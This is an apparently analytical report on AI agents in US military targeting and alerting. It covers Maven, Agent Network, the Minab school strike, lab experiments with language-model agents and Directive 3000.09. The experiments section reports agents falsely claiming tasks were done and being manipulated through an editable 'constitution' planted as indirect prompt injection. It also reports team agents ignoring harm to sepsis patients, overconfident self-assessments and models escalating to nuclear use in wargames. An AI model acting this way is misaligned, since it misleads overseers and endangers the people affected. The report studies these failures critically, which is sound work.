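Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, adds that US forces used Maven to help strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September. Stanley also testified that Maven had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", presumably for a narrower task than the one cut from weeks to hours.

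The best argument for agents here is that people previously left much of the data unexamined. An agent that finds half of the important events in video nobody would otherwise watch is a great improvement. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, drones recorded more video than analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed. A satellite company told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, estimated that his colleagues had spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

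But these figures measure speed, volume and staff numbers, not error rates. The total of 13,000 would include any strikes on the wrong building. The comparison of targeting cells comes from exercises, and a cell that matches the Iraq cell's output with a hundredth of its staff has far fewer people to notice a mistake. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but gives no measurements to support this.

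### What the commander does not see

The official assurance covers who decides to strike, but not who decides what reaches the commander and in what order. If agents go through 10,000 reports and present three options, the commander can accept or refuse each one but cannot choose a fourth that the agents discarded. The commander is also more likely to choose an option at the top of the list than one further down, especially with only a few minutes to decide. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too readily, makes this worse.

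SRI's Execution Assistant posed the same difficulty in 2003, and its evaluators never counted the alerts it had wrongly withheld. Agent Network would choose what to report from far more material. A commander may recognise a bad option but would have no such clue that a report was missing.

Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September doubted whether human approval would be enough to keep control when AI both recommends the targets and shortens the time available to intervene. At 1,000 targets a day, one person approving them all would have 86 seconds for each. Officers may have much longer if a command divides the work among many of them and reviews targets beforehand, but faster targeting still requires more reviewers or less time per review.

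Agents' omissions should be compared with those of staff officers, who have always summarised reports, left things out and put their preferred option first. A tired officer at four in the morning may well do this worse than software. Agents still have two disadvantages. A commander can ask an officer what they left out and why, while an agent's explanation may not match how it actually made the selection. Officers in different headquarters will also overlook different things, whereas copies of one agent may all overlook the same thing, much as NORAD's command posts all displayed the same simulated attack.

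Comparing mistakes made with and without the software requires records of what it contributed to each decision. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (Airwars, 2026) reports that a US military spokesperson said in March 2026 that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes. Without such records, it is also hard to settle how the rules on autonomous weapons should apply to a system that only advises.

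### More agents than anyone can check

Agent Network is a central project with named managers, but the Pentagon's own staff build most of its agents. In the spring of 2026, the Pentagon added Agent Designer to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* invited all three million personnel to build agents, with no coding experience needed. An official told Breaking Defense that staff had built more than 103,000 in under five weeks (*Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks*, 2026).

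These agents mostly do office work on unclassified networks, such as drafting reports and analysing budgets, so their number is only weak evidence about the risks of Agent Network. Staff were using them about 180,000 times a week, or fewer than two uses per agent, so many probably went unused. Some do work closer to keeping watch, including one type that analyses images and writes a report describing them. If an officer files that report without saying that an agent wrote it, another agent could later treat it as a human analyst's observation.

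Even counting the agents is difficult. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), a senior official says the first 100,000 took two weeks to build. In May, a month after the figure of 103,000, Stanley told Congress that the platform had deployed over 60,000. He may have been counting only agents that someone had put to use.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites a Pentagon intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network. The official was enthusiastic about letting people build their own agents but said that tracking how each one performs was a major challenge, and thought that governing them all would be nearly impossible. A reviewer who spent one hour on each of 103,000 agents would need about 50 working years, and would have to recheck agents whenever their owners changed the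 instructions or the company updated the model.

Officials answer that the platform has formal authorisation and that a test team evaluates its safety and reliability. Breaking Defense's source said the authorisation proved that the system met strict security controls for handling information. Those controls protect the data but do not ensure that an agent's summary is correct. By May, the platform had 1.2 million users, but only a little over 30,000 of them, or about 2.5%, had received training.

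Governing agents by what they can affect would be more workable. An agent that drafts a memo for its owner needs little supervision, but one that feeds a targeting system needs a named owner, a log and regular tests, and such agents should be few enough to check. Illia Pashkov, who runs an AI company, made a similar distinction when he told Defense One that the danger was a confident agent without "a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call".

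Other sceptics doubt that language models can do such work at all. Defense One quotes Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, who argued in 2025 that a model does only a limited amount of computation for each word fragment it produces, so it will invent answers to problems that need more. This objection is weak against agents, which can divide a problem into many steps and run ordinary programs for the calculations. The worst known failure of American targeting in 2026 seems to have begun with an old database entry, and more computation would not have helped much.

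### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 120 children, and estimates of the total death toll range from 150 to 175. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images taken well before the war showed new walls between the school and the base, and a separate entrance to the school.

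The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. But in March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a *Washington Post* report that the military's initial investigation pointed to an American strike, probably because of an intelligence error. The head of Central Command later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting.

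Information about what went wrong comes mainly from unnamed officials. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises an account in the *Los Angeles Times*. In 2019, an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Other staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates, and its replacement is years late.

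Other reports focus more on choices people made shortly before the strike. CNN's sources, quoted in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), said senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people. Semafor adds that reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target. Such a reviewer's approval adds very little evidence that the target is valid, because the reviewer and the software rely on the same wrong entry.

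Maven's role is the most disputed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a newsletter openly hostile to the administration, summarises a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. These officials said that overreliance on AI, outdated intelligence and staff cuts contributed to the strike. Some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information about a target, but it did not flag the school. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

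Both accounts could be true. If Palantir never built Maven to look for stale data, the software worked as designed, and the staff were wrong to take the lack of a warning as a sign that the data were sound. The officers at NORAD avoided a similar mistake in November 1979 by checking that the satellites were working. It is also unclear whether Maven proposed the school as a target or only failed to flag a target already on a list. The headline of Erfan's newsletter therefore goes further than the evidence.

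The Pentagon's own investigation, which began in March, might settle this, but the Pentagon had still not released its findings on 22 September, according to The Yeshiva World. Lawmakers were demanding their release by July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been almost complete for months.

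Speed made the stale entry more dangerous. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and work on target lists took minutes instead of hours. Maven could find, match and rank records faster, but a faster search didn't make a seven-year-old image more current. A simple rule that kept the software from presenting any building as a target unless someone had confirmed its use within, say, the past six months might have helped more than a better model.

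Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the system. The Yeshiva World reports that Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. This suggests that such checks were feasible earlier, though it doesn't prove that Palantir had a duty to provide them. Nobody has published figures on how many wrong targets the checks catch.

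People also have to follow up on the flags. If the new checks had flagged 5% of the 13,000 targets in Iran, staff would have had 650 cases in 38 days, or about 17 a day. Erfan reports that Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one before the war. Ten people would each have had fewer than two cases a day, but one person would have had to rush through all 17 or let most of them pass.

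Minab is also one of the better arguments for Agent Network. An agent that searched every intelligence system continuously might have found the analyst's note in 2019 and kept flagging it until somebody corrected the entry. It would have needed access to the tool that held the note, and The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the target database. Maven still cannot correct that database. If it flags an old entry and a commander removes the target from one strike list, the entry remains in the database for other systems to use until somebody updates it by hand.

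## Experiments with language-model agents left running

The Pentagon has published no test results for Agent Network, so the best evidence on how such agents behave during a long watch comes from outside the military. In 2025 and 2026, researchers gave language models tools, memory and multi-step tasks, then recorded what went wrong. None of them tested a missile-warning system, but several tested abilities that such a system would need, such as noticing that a check has failed or telling a real attack from a harmless alert.

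### Agents that ran day and night

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents around the clock for two weeks. Each agent had its own virtual machine, files, memory, email account and access to a chat server. Four used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, and many deliberately tried to make them fail.

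The software could start the agents without a message from a person. Scheduled jobs ran at set times, and a "heartbeat" prompted the agent to go through a checklist every 30 minutes by default. If nothing needed attention, the agent returned a standard reply, which the software hid from the user. Scheduled jobs and heartbeats frequently failed to run during the study, so a user who heard nothing couldn't tell whether the agent had checked and found nothing or had failed to run. A simple program that raises an alarm when a heartbeat is overdue would help, much as SRI's assistant warned the supervisor when a robot stopped reporting.

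In one request that resembled a continuous watch, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to record the time of its last check in a file and to monitor whether that file went out of date. Ash started two background scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and reported "Setup Complete!" Neither script had a stopping condition. The monitor was probably useless, because the updating script would keep the file current even if the agent had stopped working.

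Other reports by the agents were plainly false. A researcher emailed Ash a secret and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so with the researcher's approval it reset its email setup and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner could still see the message in the mailbox, and Ash had lost its access to email. In another case, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but answered the next person each time. An agent on watch could similarly report that it had warned headquarters when no message had gone out. The remedy is to confirm the result with a source other than the agent, such as headquarters.

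Most of the remaining failures came from obeying the wrong person or using up resources. Ash gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. It also deleted its memory files at the request of someone who had copied its owner's display name and opened a new private chat. Ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB each disabled a mail server, and no agent warned the owner that storage was filling up. An attacker could try to disable a watch system in the same way. The company hosting Kimi K2.5 also cut off replies on politically sensitive subjects with an "unknown error", which would be a serious fault in an agent that monitors foreign news.

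Shapira and colleagues set out to test whether such failures could happen, so they did not estimate how often they do. Their agents were early prototypes with buggy software, people prompted most of the actions, and the researchers did not measure whether an agent detected a rare event. The study is good evidence that a long-running agent can fail in these ways, but a poor guide to how often a carefully engineered system would.

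### Text planted in monitored data

A language model receives its owner's instructions and the data it is examining as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably marks which words are instructions. Suppose an intruder gives a file a name stating that the security team has approved the activity. A pattern-matching program only compares the characters with its list, but a language model interprets what the name means, and may rate the activity as less suspicious or follow an instruction in the text. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It is a particular problem for monitoring agents because the people they monitor write some of the data.

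The agents in *Agents of Chaos* resisted crude attempts to plant commands. One researcher hid commands in encoded text and in a picture of a notice pinned to a corkboard, and added tags that falsely claimed an administrator's authority. The agent refused every time, even after the researcher tried more than 14 variations of the false tags.

Another researcher succeeded with a slower method, persuading Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" on which agents should behave in particular ways. When reminded to check the constitution, Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned, and it sent the link to another agent without being asked.

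For a military network, the nearest equivalent would be a shared list of approved maintenance work. An agent has good reason to consult such a list, so one false entry could make it dismiss a real intrusion. Restricting who can edit the list would help more than teaching the agent to spot suspicious wording. The threat also depends on whether the agent's input contains text, as intelligence reports, emails and photographs of signs do but radar returns do not. Confirming a missile alert with an independent sensor that carries no text would therefore be a useful safeguard, but many cyber alerts have no such sensor to check.

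### Teams that check less

Several agents can watch more data than one, but their checks on each other can be weaker than they appear. *Agents of Chaos* describes a case in which a researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both agents rightly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the account that had supposedly been taken over, then treated their agreement with each other as further confirmation.

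*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents more systematically. In one task, the agents used 400 patient records to build software that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers tested the software on 100 other patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. It had to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500.

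No software could both catch 95% of the sepsis cases and stay within the budget. Catching 95% means treating at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to $1,445 even without a false alarm. The budget allows treatment for at most 14, so at least half of the sepsis patients would go home untreated. The agents therefore had to choose where to set a threshold.

Each team had one manager and eight programmers, all using the same Claude model. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five models. The table shows the approximate fall in the share of sepsis cases caught when a team replaced a single agent.

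| Model | Fall in detection rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 |

With Mythos Preview, the team's software missed about 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. Mythos Preview was the most capable of the five models, but capability doesn't generally predict the size of the gap. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

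Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. The manager gave each programmer one part of the software. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had found it. Some agents ignored the harm, justified it or left it to another agent. Once the researchers adjusted for testing, discovery and attempted repairs, 84% of the average gap disappeared. This is a statistical association, based on behaviour that another language model labelled from transcripts. The explanation worked less well for the recommender, where it consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

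Asking the agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task. The best remedy combined a safety lead, who could change any part of the software, with a written statement of the system's safety goals. The statement seemed to work by making each agent individually more cautious, since it barely changed how often the teams tested the whole system.

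The agents' work fairly closely resembled building an alert system, because they were building a detector and choosing how many misses to accept. But they built it in one session and did not operate it, and the study covered only Claude models. If separate agents monitored satellites, radar and messages, the system could have the same weakness if no agent had the job of sending a test event through the whole chain. NORAD's outgoing messages had a similar gap until June 1980.

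### Guessing and calibration

A watch agent that lacks the data to answer a question, for example because a satellite link is down, should report that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures something similar with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the "hallucination rate" is the share for which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining.

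In 2026 results from Artificial Analysis, the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67% of the questions correctly, leaving about a third on which it could guess or decline. At that accuracy, a model with a hallucination rate of 50% would give 16 or 17 wrong answers per 100 questions, while one with a rate of 5% would give one or two. A model with a low rate can still know very little. The lowest rate in the same results, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The questions are about facts, so the results are indirect evidence of how a model would handle a gap in sensor data.

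Many systems ask for a confidence score instead of a plain answer, as the Pentagon's planned missile-threat software would. Calibration is the match between such scores and reality. If a detector is well calibrated, 90% of the alerts it scores at 90% are true. Consider a detector that issues 100 alerts:

| Stated confidence | Alerts | True alerts | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 36 | 60% |
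| 60% | 40 | 12 | 30% |

The scores in each group are 30 points too high. The expected calibration error averages these gaps, weighted by the number of alerts in each group, so here it is also 30 points. The scores are still useful for ranking, since alerts with the higher score are true twice as often. Users could recalibrate the detector by treating a score of 90% as 60% and a score of 60% as 30%.

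Language-model agents make a similar mistake when they estimate their own success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 difficult programming tasks and asked a second agent using the same model how likely each finished solution was to work. *Last Step Matters* (2026) asked agents during long tasks how confident they were. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and Arora, 2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, and then try 87 of them.

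| Study | Average stated chance of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Kaddour and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Kaddour and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |
| *Last Step Matters*, halfway through a task | 77% | 31% |
| Khaitan and colleagues | 62% | 10% |

The last row probably exaggerates the problem, because a model that picks the open problems it rates most highly will tend to pick ones it has overrated. Resolving nine open problems is also impressive. The other results are harder to discount, but they concern success at a task, not the chance that an alert is true.

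As the programming agents worked, confidence usually fell for GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, but by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed, so a falling score was little use as a warning. Agreement between models was also misleading. Before any agent attempted the tasks, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. An officer reasonably reassured by such agreement would usually have been wrong on these tasks.

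Kaddour and colleagues got better estimates by telling the reviewing agent to look for faults. The share of failed solutions that still scored at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, adjusting the scores afterwards worked even better. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that stated confidence can be used to rank cases but is not a probability until someone recalibrates it.

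Recalibration is difficult for rare events because it depends on the base rate. In the example, 60% of the alerts scored at 90% were true, so there were three true alerts for every two false ones. If those figures came from an exercise, and attacks were 100 times rarer relative to harmless events in real use, there would be three true alerts for every 200 false ones. Only about 1.5% of the alerts with that score would then be true, even though the detector was working exactly as before.

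Training may help agents predict their own failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded small models when their stated confidence matched the outcome of text-based games. The models became better at recognising early which games they would lose, and they did not win fewer. However, this method needs many known outcomes. Office networks can supply some, but a missile watch would have to rely almost entirely on simulations.

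### Sorting real security alerts

In the experiments closest to a working watch, agents are given alerts from a computer network and asked which ones need a person's attention. *CORTEX* (2025) notes that security teams often receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, and that studies have found false-positive rates of nearly 99%, though industry reports put the figure at 40 to 45%.

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded network activity, including a staged attack, through security software. They used 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of them from the attack. For each alert, an agent using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, could search the surrounding records before closing the alert or passing it to an analyst. The researchers tested five common ways of organising the agent's work, then designed a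 sixth, called AIDA. Some counts in this table were calculated from the rates they published.

| How the agent worked | Attack alerts missed, of 225 | False alarms, of 1,022 |
|---|---|---|
| One pass with up to three searches | 91 | 1 |
| Up to five searches, each guided by the last | 116 | 15 |
| Three investigations and a majority vote | 122 | 3 |
| Investigation, then a review of its own decision | 115 | 65 |
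| Investigation, then its own checking questions | 158 | 69 |
| AIDA | 7 | 12 |

The simplest method did best of the first five and still missed 40% of the attack alerts. One reason was that the agents treated an empty search as a sign of safety, though it may only mean that they searched for the wrong thing. When the agent in the second row found no records, it dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something.

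Asking an agent to review its own decision led to more mistakes. The reviews in the fourth row corrected 16 mistakes and turned 79 correct decisions into mistakes, usually without any new evidence. The agents also searched about as much before closing an alert as before passing it on, although nobody may ever look at a closed alert again.

AIDA uses three agents. The first gathers evidence and commits to a conclusion. The second challenges that conclusion without seeing the first one's reasoning, and the third decides or asks for more evidence. The third needs stronger grounds to close an alert than the other methods required. In one case, the first agent was 95% confident that seven logins within three minutes were an attack. The second pointed out that none had failed and that all came from one internal address, as they would if a mail program kept reconnecting. The third correctly closed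 the alert.

This is a large improvement, but the sample makes it look more general than it is. Two rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A program that passed on only the alerts from those two rules would have beaten AIDA, missing five attacks and raising no false alarms, though someone would have had to know in advance which rules mattered. AIDA also missed four of the five attack alerts in the two rarest categories, which included attempts to gain administrator privileges. People want a continuous watch to catch rare events like these, but five cases are too few to give a reliable miss rate.

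The base rate was unusually favourable too, since 18% of the alerts were real. If only 1% were real, AIDA would, at the same error rates, pass analysts about 97 true alerts and 116 false ones for every 10,000 it examined. That would still greatly help a team that would otherwise have to review all 10,000. In a second scenario, where about 6% of 337 alerts were real, AIDA missed one of 20 attacks and raised two false alarms.

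*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested newer models on an easier version of the job, giving them the relevant evidence along with each alert. In a set of 100 alerts, Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognised all 50 attacks and 46 of the 50 false positives. In a set of 35, GPT-5 recognised four of the five attacks and all 30 false positives. The comparison suggests that finding the evidence is much of the difficulty, but the models and the alerts were also different. In all these experiments, other software had already raised the alerts, so the agents had no chance to catch attacks that it had missed.

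### Simulated nuclear crises

Other experiments put models in the role of national leaders. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, which ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

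At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of a strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A model's behaviour when it has plenty of time may therefore not show how it will act under a deadline. However, the deadline games also had different storylines, so time pressure may not explain the whole change.

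The results are weak evidence that a model would start a nuclear war in reality. The rules gave territory to whichever side escalated further, and a side could win by gaining enough territory, so players had a strong reason to escalate. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. He did not run the same games with people, but he cites an earlier comparison in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of test to decisions about the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control.

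Choosing a strategy in such a game is a different task from judging a sensor report. A player knows exactly what the other side did on the previous turn and has to decide how to respond, usually with no agreed right answer. An officer who sees 200 missiles on a screen has to decide whether there are any missiles, and the right answer depends on how reliable the sensors are and how rare attacks are. How cautiously a model plays Payne's games therefore may not predict whether it would recognise a false warning.

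The random accidents in Payne's games are the closest they come to a false alarm. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15% chance of becoming more extreme than the player had chosen. Only that player learned that it was an accident, while the opponent saw what looked like a deliberate attack. Two of the three moves to all-out nuclear war happened this way, after GPT-5.2 had chosen something slightly less extreme. But the escalation was real, and the opponent misread only the intention behind it, as with the Soviet training launches of March 1980. None of the games included a warning of missiles that did not exist, as happened in June 1980.

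Researchers could test that case directly by giving a model the same satellite, radar and message data with and without a deadline, varying whether the attack was real, and counting the false alarms and misses. Those counts would be more relevant to an alerting system than who won the game. Payne's findings matter more for the next step, when software such as Agent Network suggests how a commander should respond to an alert.

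## What the rules require of a system that only alerts

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, applies to weapons, so it usually does not cover software that only issues warnings, even when much depends on them. Separate rules and guidance cover nuclear launches, AI agents and civil emergency services, but they also have gaps.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current public text, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. This includes weapons that an operator can override, so Patriot in automatic mode fits the definition even with a crew watching. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's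 *Defense Primer*.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator and time the shot. The operator has to choose an individual target or a specific group, such as a particular flight of aircraft, and not just a type of target. An officer who approves an attack on six tanks in a photograph has selected the targets. If she instead sends a drone to attack any tank of that model, the drone selects the targets and counts as autonomous.

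Both kinds of weapon must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, by the people who command and operate them. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. A commander might exercise judgement beforehand, by deciding where and when to switch the weapon on. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised some of that year's changes to the directive's definitions, and noted that dozens of countries were interested in a treaty requiring "meaningful human control" instead.

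The directive also requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt. A weapon must finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask for instructions. Developers must minimise the probability and consequences of failure, which means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", but the directive gives no figure. An unintended engagement is an attack on something the operators did not mean to attack, such as the British Tornado in 2003. Failing to detect an incoming missile is not an unintended engagement, so this part of the directive deals much more with false alarms than with misses.

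### The senior review and its exceptions

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

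At the first review, reviewers check that the design allows for human judgement and accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets. At the second, they check the test results, the training and whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it doesn't work as intended. The military must also have a way to notice changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could cause failures. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions or expected targets change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

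The exceptions matter a great deal for a continuous watch. No senior review is necessary for:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles against objects such as missiles, when an attack is too fast or too large for people to direct each shot
- supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles against such objects
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, for example by jamming a radio

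These weapons must still meet the directive's testing requirements, and officials must document why they qualify. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review for urgent military need.

The directive does not ban any type of weapon, though Lawfare reports that people inside and outside the department have often thought it did. A writer for War on the Rocks, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, describes the same mistake within the Pentagon and says some campaigners outside it seemed to imagine a secret stockpile of killer robots.

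### One base, three agents

Suppose a base uses a software agent to watch for hostile drones. In the simplest version, the agent examines radar and camera data and tells a guard when a drone is approaching. The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it doesn't cover this agent. A false alert might lead the guard to shoot down a friendly aircraft, but that wouldn't make the agent a weapon system.

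The boundary is less clear if the agent's data also help aim a gun. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system broadly enough to include the equipment a weapon needs to work. An agent that supplies the gun's targeting data is arguably part of the weapon and has to go through the weapon's testing, which the same code would not need if it were connected only to a screen.

In the second version, the agent ranks the approaching drones by threat and recommends shooting, jamming or waiting. If an operator selects the target, a weapon that uses this software is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. The directive requires a weapon's technology and data sources to be transparent to the relevant staff, but it sets no minimum time for the operator's choice and no limit on how many candidates the software may discard first. An agent could reject 97 of 100 tracks, and an operator who chose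 from the remaining three would still count as selecting the target. This gap is the weakest part of the directive for software such as Agent Network, which leaves the formal decision to a commander but influences what the commander considers.

In the third version, an alert makes the gun fire unless an operator stops it, so the gun and its software are now an autonomous weapon system. They would probably still avoid the senior review under the exception for defending bases, as long as the intended targets are drones. The exception depends on intended use, so a system that could mistake a crewed aircraft for a drone would still qualify, and that danger has to be caught in testing.

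The table compares these versions with other responses to an alert.

| What follows the alert | Does the directive apply? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A guard sees a message | No, unless the agent is part of a weapon system | No |
| An operator selects a target from a ranked list, and a weapon fires | Yes | No |
| A jammer automatically cuts the drone's radio link | Yes | No |
| A gun fires at the drone while an operator can stop it | Yes | No |
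| A gun fires at the drone and nobody can stop it | Yes | Yes |
| An agent locks a network account | No | No |
| Crews start the engines of their bombers | No | No |

The account lockout is exempt because the directive excludes all autonomous "cyberspace capabilities". That exclusion covers the defensive agents the Army wants as well as those meant to attack other people's networks. An agent that disconnected a soldier's radio in combat could lead to deaths, yet the directive wouldn't apply to it. Other military rules would, but they don't include this review.

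The last row describes what happened at Strategic Air Command in June 1980. Automating that step would make a false alert much more dangerous, but the directive would not apply to it because nobody had fired a weapon.

### The revision due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update, so the 2023 text is still the one to follow.

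The memorandum covers more software than the directive does. It requires all AI used for national security, including AI that only raises alerts, to be reliable, robust and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system, and robustness as maintaining performance even outside the intended conditions. It also requires safeguards against a company disabling or substantially changing an AI system without the government's knowledge, which would matter if a supplier updated the model behind a missile-warning agent. But the memorandum sets no error rates, and its main purpose is to speed up the adoption of AI.

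A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth with concerns that a rapid update could shorten testing and reduce human judgement. His office published some of his questions, including how the new version would prevent autonomous systems from killing American troops by mistake.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence authorisation act for 2027 would put more of the existing rules into law, including the review process, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also specify in more detail what human judgement requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Such records might have settled the dispute over Maven's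 part in the Minab strike.

The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses. This could be very useful for systems that watch for rare events, because near misses are much more common than disasters. NORAD kept no records of its computer faults until June 1980, so it could only guess how often they had caused false alerts.

Rules like these need people to enforce them. The draft gives much of the work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department had proposed cutting by two-thirds. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

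### The dispute over the definition

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the update should change what counts as an autonomous weapon. Officials still tend to picture a drone or a missile, but the important choices increasingly happen in software that combines sensor data, picks targets and assigns weapons to them. CSIS wants the definition to include any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs inside a munition or commands one from elsewhere. CSIS also supports autonomy and wants the United States to experiment with it now, because Russia is learning from its use in Ukraine.

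Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, agrees that people don't share one understanding of "autonomous weapons", but thinks tighter definitions would be enough. The directive's wording partly supports this. Its definition depends on what a system can do and never mentions drones or any other physical form. If software chooses a target and orders a missile launch without human approval, the software and the missile together already seem to meet the definition.

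CSIS also proposes, more broadly, that the directive cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". This would include Agent Network and probably many alerting agents, since an alert can lead to a strike. It might also include an agent that schedules fuel deliveries for bombers. Three senior officials couldn't review all of these agents properly, and they would probably start approving them as a matter of routine.

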